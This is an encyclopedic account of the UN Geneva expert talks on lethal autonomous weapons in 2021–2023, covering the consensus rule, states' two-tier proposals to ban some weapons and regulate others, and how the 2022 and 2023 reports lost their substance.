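# The UN expert talks on autonomous weapons in 2022 and 2023, and the two-tier debate

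## The convention, the consensus rule and the failed review conference of 2021

The UN expert talks on autonomous weapons are diplomatic meetings in Geneva at which governments discuss whether, and how, to limit weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. They began as informal meetings in 2014 and have continued since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts (the "expert group"). In 2022 and 2023 most of the participating states came to favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. But the group can adopt a text only if no state objects, and its reports lost most of their substance. This section explains why by describing the treaty under which the group works, how it takes decisions, and the failed review conference of December 2021.

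### The treaty and its protocols

The *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW) of 1980 entered into force in December 1983. The United Nations Treaty Collection lists 128 states as parties, which the treaty calls "High Contracting Parties". The convention itself contains only general provisions, and the bans and restrictions on specific weapons are in protocols attached to it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts five protocols: on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, on mines and booby traps, on incendiary weapons, on blinding lasers and on explosive remnants of war. The laser protocol of 1995 is the nearest precedent for a rule on autonomous weapons, since states adopted it before anybody had used such a laser.

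Under Article 8, any party may propose a new protocol on a kind of weapon that the existing ones do not cover. The UN Secretary-General notifies the other parties and, if a majority of them (at least eighteen) agree, convenes a conference open to all states. That conference may then agree on the protocol. A review conference can also take up such a proposal. The protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, and it binds only states that consent. The United States, for example, joined the convention in 1995 but accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons only in 2009. A state that dislikes a protocol can therefore stay out of it, but the consensus rule also lets that state block the protocol for everyone else.

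The parties to the convention meet every year, and about every five years they hold a larger review conference. The expert group works below both. It discusses, drafts and reports, while the annual meeting or the review conference decides what to do with the report and sets the group's next mandate, which covers its task, its number of meeting days and the body to which it reports. Because the group is open to all parties, much the same governments sit in all three bodies, and a state that opposes a text in one can object to it again in the next.

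### The weapons and the law

In these talks, the working definition of an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. (UN texts say "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and states dispute the exact definition.) For example, a soldier might send a small armed quadcopter over a stretch of road, where its software compares the camera image with stored profiles of military vehicles and it dives at the first match without anyone having approved that strike. Something like this may already have happened. A UN Security Council report of 2021 stated that lethal autonomous weapons systems had attacked fighters in Libya in 2020, though Sauer (2021), a long-term observer of the talks, cautioned that the role of the quadcopters remained somewhat unclear.

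Most of the legal argument relies on three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

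In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a yearbook chapter for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Bruun (2022) describes two camps on whether a human has to make these judgements. Austria, Brazil and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), among others, argued that IHL requires value judgements that nobody can delegate to a machine. France, Japan, Russia and the United States answered that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines may improve compliance.

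By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, which remained its main common ground. Under these principles, IHL applies to autonomous weapons, humans rather than machines remain responsible for their use, and compliance with the law requires some type and degree of human–machine interaction. The principles do not specify how much interaction is enough.

The two-tier approach is meant to go further than that. In the following yearbook's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Boulanin defines it as a scheme that would prohibit certain autonomous weapons and place specific limits and requirements on the development and use of all others.

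### How consensus works

The consensus rule comes from the practice of the parties, who also write it into the expert group's mandate. The blog Disarmament Insight (2011) points out that the word "consensus" does not occur in Article 8. UNODA (2026) notes that the First Committee of the General Assembly, which also deals with disarmament, can vote.

A 2005 UN legal opinion, which Human Rights Watch cites in *An Agenda for Action* (2022), defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". Any party, however small, can therefore block a text it dislikes by objecting, or let it pass by staying silent. Human Rights Watch argues that the major military powers are the most likely to hold out alone, for political and strategic reasons. This seems right as a tendency, although Cuba also objected in 2021.

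A state can object at several points. A formal session needs an agenda and rules of procedure before it can discuss substance. Russia held up the agenda in March 2022, and a dispute over the rules of procedure held up the annual meeting of November 2023. The session's final report also needs consensus, so a single delegation can have a passage removed. The group needs consensus again to recommend a new mandate, as does the annual meeting or review conference to approve it. This favours states that want less, because the group has no further task without a mandate. States that want a treaty therefore usually accept whatever the most reluctant state will tolerate.

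One argument for the consensus rule is that a protocol that the United States and Russia opposed would bind neither of them. The convention's preamble stresses how desirable it is that all states join, "especially the militarily significant States". The policy brief *Majorities, Not Consensus* nevertheless urged the parties in 2021 to switch to majority voting, arguing that consensus had repeatedly blocked progress and that the treaty's supporters would otherwise go elsewhere. The parties would probably need consensus to make that change.

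When a formal session gets stuck, the chair can continue in informal mode. The normal rules of procedure then no longer apply, as Boulanin explains, and delegations can at least talk about substance. But informal talks leave little record. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) covers three days of exchanges in March 2022 in a single sentence, which records only that the meetings took place "in an informal format". Human Rights Watch complained that these meetings were held behind closed doors and had no procedural significance.

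When the talks move into informal mode, observers such as the ICRC and non-governmental organisations may be excluded, or it may be their only chance to speak. In November 2023 Russia wanted to let them speak only in informal mode, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, a bulletin from Reaching Critical Will, a feminist disarmament group that follows the meetings. This would have kept their statements out of the formal proceedings.

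### The expert group's report of 2021

In 2019 the parties asked the group to consider, clarify and possibly develop the "normative and operational framework" for autonomous weapons, meaning the rules and practices, binding or not, that should govern them. The group's recommendations were due at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Russia refused any formal meeting that was not fully in person, so the consultations of June and July 2021 were informal and online, as Acheson (2021) reported in *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence*. From August the group could meet in Geneva again, and it met for 20 days, more than in any earlier year.

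The chair, Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, had drawn the states' proposals together in a paper that he revised from August to December. He suggested that the review conference turn the agreed substance into a political declaration and adopt a new mandate to work towards an "instrument". Bruun describes objections from different states to many separate points.

| Point at issue | Who objected | On what ground |
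|---|---|---|
| A political declaration based on the chair's paper | India, Turkey, United States | Premature and too far-reaching; it went beyond language the group had already agreed |
| A mandate to work towards an "instrument" | United States | The word suggested a preference for a treaty |
| Any mandate more ambitious than that of 2019 | Russia | It wanted the old mandate renewed |
| "Human control" as the legal standard | Canada, Israel, United States | They opposed the term; "judgement" and "involvement" were the alternatives under discussion |
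| Detailed language on national reviews of new weapons | India | Too prescriptive; such reviews are a national matter |
| A passage on bias in targeting algorithms | Russia, United States | Premature; a subject for later work |
| Widening the group's subject beyond "lethal" systems | India, Israel, Russia | They regarded the qualifier as important |

Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico pressed from the other side, arguing that a declaration that merely repeated the guiding principles would misrepresent the progress of the past years. Pecsteen asked the delegations to embrace "constructive ambiguity", but they did not. According to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference*, an account from the campaign for a treaty, the draft had still proposed a mandate to "negotiate an instrument", but the substantive content was removed on the last day, 8 December.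 The group adopted a few paragraphs with no recommendation on a future mandate. One recorded that the group had considered different proposals on how to reflect its deliberations "but no consensus was reached".

Accounts differ on who was to blame. Stop Killer Robots named the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia. Boulanin attributes much of the failure to Russia and a handful of others, "India and Cuba in particular", which opposed most elements of the draft. The lists differ partly because the campaigners counted states that stood in the way of regulation, while Boulanin looked at which states fought the text. Bruun lists Cuba among the states that recommended a treaty, so opposing a chair's draft does not reliably indicate opposition to new law.

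Pecsteen turned the lost sections into a chair's summary, annexed to the report under his sole responsibility. No state had agreed to it, so it carried much less weight than agreed text, but it is still the best record of where the group stood. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* lists the elements the summary offered as a possible basis for consensus. One was that it is unlawful to use a weapon whose effects nobody can limit as IHL requires. Another was that states must ensure that a human operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context, including through constraints on the weapon and on the parameters of its use. These two elements already resemble the prohibition and regulation of the two-tier approach.

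The summary also set out four policy options, which it treated as not necessarily mutually exclusive: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice, and no further legal measures.

### The Sixth Review Conference

The review conference met in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 2021 under Ambassador Yann Hwang of France. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than 100 states, spoke of an "urgent need" for a binding instrument, and New Zealand and South Africa called for negotiations. Human Rights Watch names Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as opponents of a binding protocol.

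Delegations worked out the mandate largely in private. Acheson (2021) reports in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* that when the text came before a committee of the conference on 16 December, nearly every delegation that spoke regretted its lack of ambition. Austria found the logic of "something being better than nothing" unconvincing on such an urgent matter, and warned that such a broad mandate risked protracted discussion. The United States replied that disappointment was not the same as failure, and that multilateralism essentially meant recognising differences and working until consensus came. Acheson, who advocates a ban, calls the result capitulation rather than compromise, and reports that Russia objected even to references to Pecsteen's summary.

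The next day the conference adopted the decision. The expert group was to continue and to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account "the example of existing protocols" and other options. It was also to adopt its report by consensus and submit it to the annual meeting. It would have ten days in 2022, although most delegations had preferred 15 or 20. The treaty's supporters probably valued the mention of existing protocols because it left room for a state to propose a new one. But the decision did not instruct the group to negotiate anything. Klare (2022), in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, cites experts who saw no mandate in it for substantive work on a binding measure.

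Incendiary weapons were also affected at the conference, where Russia and Cuba blocked an Irish proposal to hold informal consultations on the protocol that covers them. Human Rights Watch cited this in *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) as evidence that the forum itself was the problem. The argument has some force, since two states could prevent even informal talks about an existing protocol.

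On the last day, Switzerland (2021) read out a joint statement for sixteen states. Eleven were European (Switzerland, Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden), and the others were Brazil, Chile, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. They called the end of the expert group's work deeply disappointing and said that its next mandate should have been clearer and more ambitious. They also said that nobody should abuse the consensus practice and that states should invoke it "responsibly and seldom, and only when all other avenues are exhausted". Boulanin reads this as a condemnation of Russia that does not name it. The sixteen conceded that agreement on which autonomous weapons to regulate, and how, had "not necessarily emerged yet", so by their own account the consensus rule was not the only problem. Brazil, Chile and Mexico went further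 in a separate statement, indicating that they would consider a route outside the CCW, such as the General Assembly, where a majority can decide.

On 11 February 2022 the parties designated Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, one of the sixteen, to chair the expert group. They used a written silence procedure, in which a nomination stands unless a party objects before the deadline.

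## What states proposed to prohibit and to regulate

UNODA lists eleven papers from states for the expert group's 2022 sessions and six for its 2023 sessions. Most sponsors adopted some version of the two-tier approach, but they drew the line between banned and regulated weapons in different places and disagreed on whether any of the proposed bans or regulations should become law.

### Where each proposal drew the line

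In July 2022, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) asked the group to seek consensus on a "two-tier approach". The UN document names only these seven as sponsors, though some accounts add Italy, perhaps because it co-sponsored a paper with Germany, Luxembourg and Norway two years later (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). The seven would outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". For all other lethal weapons with autonomous functions, they wanted "appropriate human control". Commanders would have to be able to predict and explain what the weapon does, limit its time and area of operation, and approve any substantial change to its mission. They would also need a way to switch it off, "unless technically not feasible". The seven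 framed these measures as commitments by states and did not ask for a treaty.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) sorts weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- it carries a sufficient lethal payload;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
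- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- it learns by itself, in ways that exceed human expectations.

China suggested a legal instrument against weapons with all five characteristics, modelled on the protocol on blinding lasers. Under its proposal, acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous, but they would have to remain under human control, comply with IHL and allow humans to suspend them at any time. Each country would choose its own measures for acceptable weapons.

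*Draft Protocol VI* (2022), sponsored by Argentina and ten other states, was the most complete treaty text of that year. Seven of the eleven sponsors are Latin American, and the others are Kazakhstan, Nigeria, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. (*Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023) lists only eight.) The draft bans an autonomous weapon if its functions are designed for attacks outside "meaningful human control" and its use also fails to comply with IHL or the dictates of public conscience. Read literally, the ban would not cover a weapon outside human control if its use was otherwise lawful. The sponsors probably did not intend that, because the next clause requires meaningful human control over every weapon with autonomous functions. They also wanted states to register and track such weapons, keep socially biased data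 sets out of them and report every year on compliance. In 2023 all eleven submitted another paper with Colombia, Palestine and Peru.

Chile and Mexico's *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022) would prohibit a weapon on any one of three grounds: humans cannot control it, nobody can use it in compliance with IHL, or its effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained. For other weapons, the operator would have to approve the operational context, supervise the weapon constantly and be able to deactivate it. National reviewers would have to refuse authorisation whenever they were less than fully certain about a new weapon's reliability and effects, a standard that few complex weapons of any kind would meet.

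The United States and five allies stayed closest to existing law. Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) proposed *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies*, which each state would implement "as appropriate" in its own system. They turned much of it into *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), and Poland joined them in a later version. The draft articles would prohibit designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians, to conduct attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm, or to conduct attacks for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible. The remaining articles spell out distinction, proportionality, precautions and accountability. For example, a combatant may rely on a weapon's autonomous functions only in good faith and with due diligence. Due diligence depends partly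 on how well the functions are likely to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is.

Three individual papers from 2023 went further. Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) would ban, among others, any weapon that makes decisions on the use of force without human control over those decisions. All other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military objectives "by nature", and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

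The State of Palestine (2023) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target humans directly and those that cannot be used with meaningful human control. Such control requires the weapon to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, which means that people can be held responsible for what it does. Palestine would still count a weapon as autonomous if its operator clicks to accept a target without considering what it is, because that input is only "nominal".

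Austria (2023) derived its proposed ban from the duties of the people who authorise an attack. They must understand what will trigger the weapon, assess the context in which it will operate, and limit its duration, area and number of engagements so that they can make an informed judgement about the outcome. Austria would prohibit any weapon that does not allow them to do all of this. It would also ban weapons that select and engage people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person".

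The ICRC had recommended a similar scheme in May 2021. It wanted new binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that apply force against people, and would limit the targets of all others and the duration, area and situations of their use. In a later submission, the ICRC advised that the need for human control should guide the drafting of a treaty even if the text does not name it as a requirement.

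In its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), Russia denied that new rules are necessary. It later repeated that IHL "does not need to be adapted" to these weapons (Russia, 2024).

### Three weapons, as an illustration

The three hypothetical weapons below illustrate the differences. The verdicts are based on the texts, but no state has endorsed these verdicts, and some are debatable.

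1. A gun on a warship shoots down incoming missiles. The crew turns it on when they expect an attack and can turn it off at any time.
2. A munition searches 100 square kilometres of land for military radars for six hours and dives at the first one it finds. Some civilians live in the area, and nobody can contact the munition after launch.
3. A small drone attacks people who match a sensor profile, such as the shape and heat of a person carrying a rifle. Its operator can call it back, but it does not recognise that somebody is wounded or surrendering.

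| Proposal | Legal form | Missile defence gun | Radar-hunting munition | Drone against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven European states | Commitments, no treaty specified | Allowed | Allowed if its behaviour is foreseeable | Outside the ban; use must comply with IHL |
| China | Legal ban; national rules for the rest | Acceptable | In neither class | In neither class |
| Draft Protocol VI | CCW protocol | Allowed | Probably breaches the duty of human control | Banned if also outside meaningful human control |
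| Chile and Mexico | Binding instrument | Allowed | Not allowed without a way to stop it | Banned if it cannot comply with IHL |
| US-led draft articles | Non-binding | Allowed | Allowed if expected civilian harm is not excessive | Allowed where it can distinguish reliably enough |
| Pakistan | CCW protocol | Allowed if no civilians are near | Not allowed | Banned |
| Palestine | Binding instrument | Allowed | Permitted target, but not without supervision | Banned |
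| Austria | International legal regulation | Allowed | Probably banned | Banned if it violates human dignity |
| ICRC | Binding rules | Allowed | Not allowed without a way to intervene | Banned |
| Russia | No new rules | Existing IHL | Existing IHL | Existing IHL |

All the proposals would allow the naval gun, although Pakistan's condition would make it harder to use near a busy shipping lane. There is therefore little support in these texts for the fear that a two-tier treaty would deprive navies of their defences.

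States disagree about the munition mainly because nobody can stop it after launch. The European exception for cases where deactivation is "technically not feasible" could cover it, and the US-led group treats self-deactivation and monitoring as possible measures rather than strict requirements. Palestine names military radar as an example of a suitable target, but wants such weapons to operate only briefly, in a limited space, and with humans able to intervene. Under Austria's test, whether the munition is allowed depends on what the commander can know at launch. If a convoy of refugees stopped beside the radar in the fifth hour, the commander could not have foreseen it and could not call the munition back.

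The munition also fits neither category in China's scheme. It is not "acceptable", because humans cannot suspend it, but it is not "unacceptable" either, because it does not kill indiscriminately or evolve. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* also treats the five traits as cumulative, so a weapon that lacks any one of them escapes the ban. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, which draws on interviews with Chinese delegates, calls the threshold extremely high. The delegates did not consider their definition narrow, because they expected rapid technological progress to soon produce weapons without any human oversight. Even so, it is hard to see why an army would want a weapon with all five traits.

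The proposals differ most on the drone. Palestine and the ICRC would ban it because it targets people. Pakistan proposes no such ban, but its rule that weapons may target only objects would have the same effect. The European and US-led groups would allow or prohibit the drone depending on how and where someone uses it.

### Whether a ban on unlawful weapons adds anything

One objection to the European and US-led texts is that their first tier is circular. If the law already forbids weapons that nobody can use lawfully, a rule against them prohibits nothing new. The seven European states themselves describe weapons that cannot comply with IHL as "de facto prohibited". Acheson (2023), in *Taking on the War-Builders*, finds their narrower category, weapons completely outside a chain of command, no more useful, because people always develop and deploy a weapon within some chain of command. Such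 a weapon arguably cannot exist unless other machines build and deploy it. Moyes and Sohrabi (2023), in *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere*, call the European formulation "fantastical" and say the US-led one adds little clarity. They write for Article 36, an organisation that wants a treaty.

In March 2023, Acheson reports, Russia took the same reasoning further and argued that a ban is necessary only if a weapon could never be used in accordance with IHL. Many highly autonomous weapons are already in service, so it is possible that all such weapons could be lawful in some circumstances, and under Russia's test the first tier may prohibit nothing.

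The US-led group can reply that its text does more than repeat the law. IHL mostly governs how armed forces use weapons, whereas the draft articles also cover what states must not design and which tests to run during development. This addition is real but modest. The word "invariably" sets a very low standard for designers, since a weapon that caused excessive harm in nine attacks out of ten would meet it.

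Supporters of a treaty argue instead that existing law does not settle the main question. Chile and Mexico argue that its basic rules date from a time when humans made the value judgements at the moment of using force. Palestine pointed out in March 2023 that nearly every delegation considered predictability, explainability and traceability important, yet IHL codifies none of them. States also remained split over whether IHL requires human control. Israel denied at the same session that it does, arguing that IHL does not prescribe how states should comply, while Chile and Mexico find an implicit requirement in it.

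This disagreement seems to be the strongest argument against a circular ban. If states interpret IHL in opposite ways, a promise to ban whatever IHL forbids lets each of them go on as before. Austria made this point in 2021 when it called for clear binding rules to avoid "legal insecurity or ambiguities", as Human Rights Watch reported. The objection does not apply to Austria's own proposal or to the one from Chile and Mexico, because people can at least investigate whether a commander can understand, limit and stop a weapon.

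### Weapons aimed at people

In 2021 an informal group of ten mainly Latin American states proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots argued in the talks that such weapons would be unethical. Palestine's 2023 paper gives the fullest reasons.

To attack people, an autonomous weapon needs a data pattern that represents a human being, such as a face, a body temperature or a way of walking. Palestine argues on ethical grounds that it is dehumanising to reduce people to such patterns in order to use force against them, because a machine cannot respect dignity or show compassion. The legal argument is that whether somebody is a lawful target depends on what they are doing at the time. A fighter who surrenders or is badly wounded is protected from that moment, but the pattern was created earlier and somewhere else. Profiles might also treat every man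 of military age as a combatant. Keeping the weapon to areas without civilians would not solve the problem, because medics and wounded fighters may still be there.

The main reply is that IHL permits attacks on combatants, and that machines might carry them out with fewer mistakes. Japan argued in March 2023 that faster data processing would improve distinction and accuracy. The US-led articles therefore apply the same tests whether the target is a person or a radar. One could also argue that a strike on a radar station may kill its crew, and that existing weapons such as artillery shells are also incapable of compassion.

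The legal argument against the drone is convincing as long as sensors cannot recognise surrender or injury, but better sensors would weaken it. No technical improvement would weaken the argument from dignity, but its supporters have to explain why it is worse for a machine to select a soldier by a data pattern than for a shell to kill the same soldier unseen. Palestine is consistent in counting mines and motion-triggered guns as autonomous weapons, but its ban would therefore cover weapons that have long existed. Austria's wording avoids some of these difficulties by leaving open which attacks on people violate dignity. That may make it easier to accept, but states would still have to argue about what it covers.

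### Content first, treaty later?

The proposals also differed on legal form, as the table shows. Some were for a treaty and others for non-binding articles. The United Kingdom's *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (2022) proposed a third form, a manual on how IHL applies to these weapons, with examples of good practice. The models for this manual included the Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law on cyber operations.

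The case for waiting is that states should work out which rules they need before deciding whether to put them in a treaty. Canada, a sponsor of the US-led texts, argued in March 2023 that voluntary guidelines do not rule out a treaty, which states could pursue once they agreed on definitions. The United States likewise described the task in 2024 as articulating how the rules of IHL apply to autonomous weapons. This order has some merit, because states can hardly judge a treaty without knowing what it would prohibit, and they may discuss details more freely if they have not yet promised to be bound.

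Acheson replies that certain states have deliberately drawn out the search for definitions to prevent binding rules. That motive is hard to prove, but delay could plausibly have this effect in a forum where any state can keep a question open. Pakistan objects that other states cannot verify purely national measures, and that voluntary steps can complement binding rules but not replace them. Chile and Mexico fear that states would adopt different standards.

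The last article of the US-led text provides that the draft articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". The sponsors had therefore already chosen a form, at least for this document. States also cannot easily separate form from content, because a government may accept strict wording in a guideline that it would refuse in a treaty. The maxim is a good reason to begin with the content, but it would justify leaving the form open only for a limited time, and none of the sponsors proposed a date for deciding.

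### How wide the support was

Many states supported the two-tier approach. Argentina and 22 other states (2022), including Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland, undertook to work towards prohibiting autonomous weapons that are not sufficiently predictable or controllable and placing limits on the others. The Non-Aligned Movement (2022) repeated its call for a binding instrument and insisted that codes of conduct and other voluntary measures could not replace one. In May 2023, 52 states supported the two-tier approach in a joint statement.

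These numbers do not add up to a majority for any one text. India, for example, belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, yet it opposed even a political declaration in 2021. A state that supported two tiers could want to ban every weapon that targets people or only weapons that nobody is likely to build, and it could want a treaty or reject one. Reaching Critical Will noted in July 2022 that states agreed on two tracks but still differed over what to prohibit and what to regulate. Moyes and Sohrabi found the March 2023 discussions productive and saw some convergence on content, but they report that a number of states quietly pointed out at the close of the session that their positions had not changed.

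## What the chair drafted and what the 2022 and 2023 reports kept

In both years Damico, the chair, tried to turn the overlap between the proposals into conclusions that every state could accept, but the group adopted a report with much less substance than his draft. In 2022 the group spent much of its time on procedure, mostly because of Russia. In 2023 the delegations did negotiate the text, and objections came from more sides.

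### The blocked agenda of March 2022

The first session opened on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and most delegations condemned the invasion in their opening statements. Russia asked the group to postpone the meeting and would not let it adopt the agenda. Russia argued that the meeting discriminated against its delegation because Western sanctions prevented some of its experts from flying directly from Moscow to Geneva.

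*We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (Acheson, 2022) records the replies. Germany answered that the journey was less convenient but still possible, and that Russia had chosen not to send anyone from its capital. Switzerland said it had no travel restrictions that would keep Russian officials out. The United Kingdom recalled that pandemic rules had kept it and a few other states away from the review conference three months earlier, and that none of them had held up the conference. The British comparison seems the most damaging to Russia's case. Russia's experts could not easily have joined online either, because the parties had decided to meet in person, the format Russia itself had insisted on in 2021.

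After two days Damico gave up on the agenda and continued in informal mode from 9 to 11 March. The webcast was turned off at Russia's insistence, so only people in Geneva could follow the talks. Delegations discussed the US-led principles, the British proposal for a manual and ten states' "roadmap" towards a new protocol. New Zealand reportedly objected that the US-led principles seemed to permit weapons that select targets without a human operator. Boulanin writes that Russia mostly stayed silent, except to answer remarks about Ukraine. Stop Killer Robots calculated that the dispute had used up 20 per cent of the group's time for the year.

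### The July 2022 draft

Damico held six days of informal consultations between April and June and presented a draft report when the group met again on 25 July. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists that draft, a partial revision of 28 July and a complete revision of 29 July.

The substance was in paragraphs 17 to 20. As Boulanin describes them, paragraphs 17 and 18 covered possible limits and requirements for the design and use of autonomous weapons. Paragraph 19 tried to clarify what human involvement IHL requires, such as human control or human judgement. Paragraph 20 dealt with the responsibility of states for internationally wrongful acts, meaning breaches of international law.

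Comments from the time show more of what the draft contained. Moyes (2022), in *Comments by Richard Moyes, Article 36*, told the group that the draft's central paragraphs offered a chance to recognise that operators need to understand what will trigger a weapon, including things they do not intend to attack. Operators also have to limit the area and duration of its use enough to make real legal judgements, he said, and states should prohibit systems that nobody can use in line with these obligations. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2022) likewise found that the draft recognised that some autonomous weapons must never be used and that states must control and limit the others, which is the two-tier approach in outline.

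Moyes also noticed a smaller change in paragraph 15, which called the CCW "the appropriate forum" for the subject, as the seven European states had proposed. The 2019 guiding principles call it "an" appropriate forum. Saying "the" would have given states an argument against taking the matter to the General Assembly.

Boulanin calls the discussions intense but generally constructive. Russia, Cuba and to some extent India criticised most aspects of the text and spent much of their speaking time on formalities. On substance, Russia argued that nothing in IHL or the principles of humanity justified the "imposition of restrictive regimes" on these weapons, as Acheson (2022) reported in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*. Cuba took nearly the opposite view, telling the group that "there are no good weapons" and that the convention exists to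 prohibit and govern them.

Other states found the draft too weak or misdirected. *Mitigating risk means prohibiting autonomous weapon systems* (Acheson, 2022) reports that on 27 July Ireland said that "weapons that are illegal are illegal" would satisfy neither the mandate nor the public. Pakistan objected to the passages on risk mitigation because they gave the impression that armed forces could use autonomous weapons lawfully, which Pakistan thought nobody had yet established. Chile and Mexico saw risk mitigation as the foundation of prohibitions and regulations, not as a separate category. These states would probably have accepted the draft as a step forward, but their objections suggest that it would have needed much more work even if Russia had not taken part.

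### What the 2022 report kept

On 29 July Damico met delegations one by one, then presented a text without most of this. *Road to nowhere* (Acheson, 2022) reports that a "tiny handful of states" had refused to accept the details on possible measures and on control, which the group had spent most of the week negotiating.

Four paragraphs of conclusions remained. In the first (paragraph 16), the group recalled its mandate to "elaborate" possible measures and recorded that it had "discussed the elaboration" of them. Paragraph 17 lists what delegations had proposed: binding instruments under the CCW, a non-binding instrument, clarity on how to implement existing law, an option that "prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL", and no further legal measures. The group did not rank or choose among these options. Paragraph 18 repeats that the right to choose means of warfare is not unlimited and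 that international law and ethical perspectives should guide the group.

State responsibility was the only subject from the draft's four central paragraphs that the group clearly kept. In paragraph 19 the group recognised two points that are true of any weapon: a state is responsible for its wrongful acts, "including those potentially involving" these weapons, and the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL.

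Delegations also fought over how the report should describe their meetings. *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum* (Acheson, 2022) recounts that Russia wanted the report to state that nobody had objected to the informal format in March, although nearly every other participant had spent two days objecting. Russia also wanted the report to date the substantive discussions to 25 and 26 July alone, arguing that informal talks do not count. When the United States suggested explaining why those talks had been informal, Russia objected. Russia got most of what it wanted. The United Nations text mentions the informal format without giving a reason and dates the discussion of the main agenda item to 25 and 26 July, but it does not claim that nobody had objected. Anyone who relied on the report alone would conclude that the group had spent only two days of the year on substance.

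Most participants wanted 20 days of meetings and a new mandate that reflected the two-tier approach. The group recommended keeping the task from the 2021 mandate, changing only "consider proposals" to "intensify the consideration of proposals". The sentence about law and ethics was dropped from the mandate and appears only in the conclusions. The annual meeting in November 2022 accepted this wording and allowed ten days for 2023, the number Russia had insisted on.

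Article 36's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022) describes Damico's draft as "succinct but valuable" and says Russia effectively vetoed any progress. The claim about Russia is largely fair for 2022, though it leaves out Cuba and India.

### The May 2023 draft and the adopted report

In March 2023 the group held a full formal session on the proposals, and most states supported two tiers. On 6 May, nine days before the second session, Damico circulated a longer and more ambitious draft of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023). The table compares this draft with the adopted text, which the UN also issued in French as *Rapport du Groupe d’experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023).

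| Subject | Draft of 6 May | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | Weapons that "identify, select, track, and apply force to targets, without further human intervention" | None; any characterisation should consider how the technology may develop |
| Prohibition | No deployment or use if the effects in attacks cannot be "anticipated and controlled" as IHL requires | No use if the weapons are "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" |
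| Targets, duration, area and scale | Design and use "must include" measures to control or limit them where appropriate, such as self-deactivation | States should limit them where necessary; no mention of self-deactivation |
| Predictability and explainability | Systems must be sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable | Nothing |
| Ability to interrupt | Those responsible must be able, where feasible, to interrupt or disable the system as IHL compliance requires | "Control" is needed to comply with international law; nothing on interrupting |
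| Accountability | Responsible chain of command, design that lets investigators attribute responsibility, training, investigation of incidents | Appropriate training and instructions for operators |
| Next mandate | Develop "a single set of measures" by consensus | The annual meeting should decide |

Damico had already made concessions in the draft. It contains many qualifiers such as "where appropriate" and "where feasible", and its prohibition mentions neither ethics nor human control because they lacked sufficient support. At least thirteen states criticised this omission, including Austria, Cuba, Denmark, Germany, Pakistan, Palestine and Sweden.

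### Who objected in 2023, and why

In *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, Boulanin uses recordings of the meetings to trace the objections to Damico's characterisation of autonomous weapons. Damico had included it partly because India and Türkiye wanted conceptual clarity, and had used the most common working definition. China found the wording not clear enough. Although talks about these weapons had gone on for nearly a decade, Russia said the group had not discussed the question enough to put such wording in a report.

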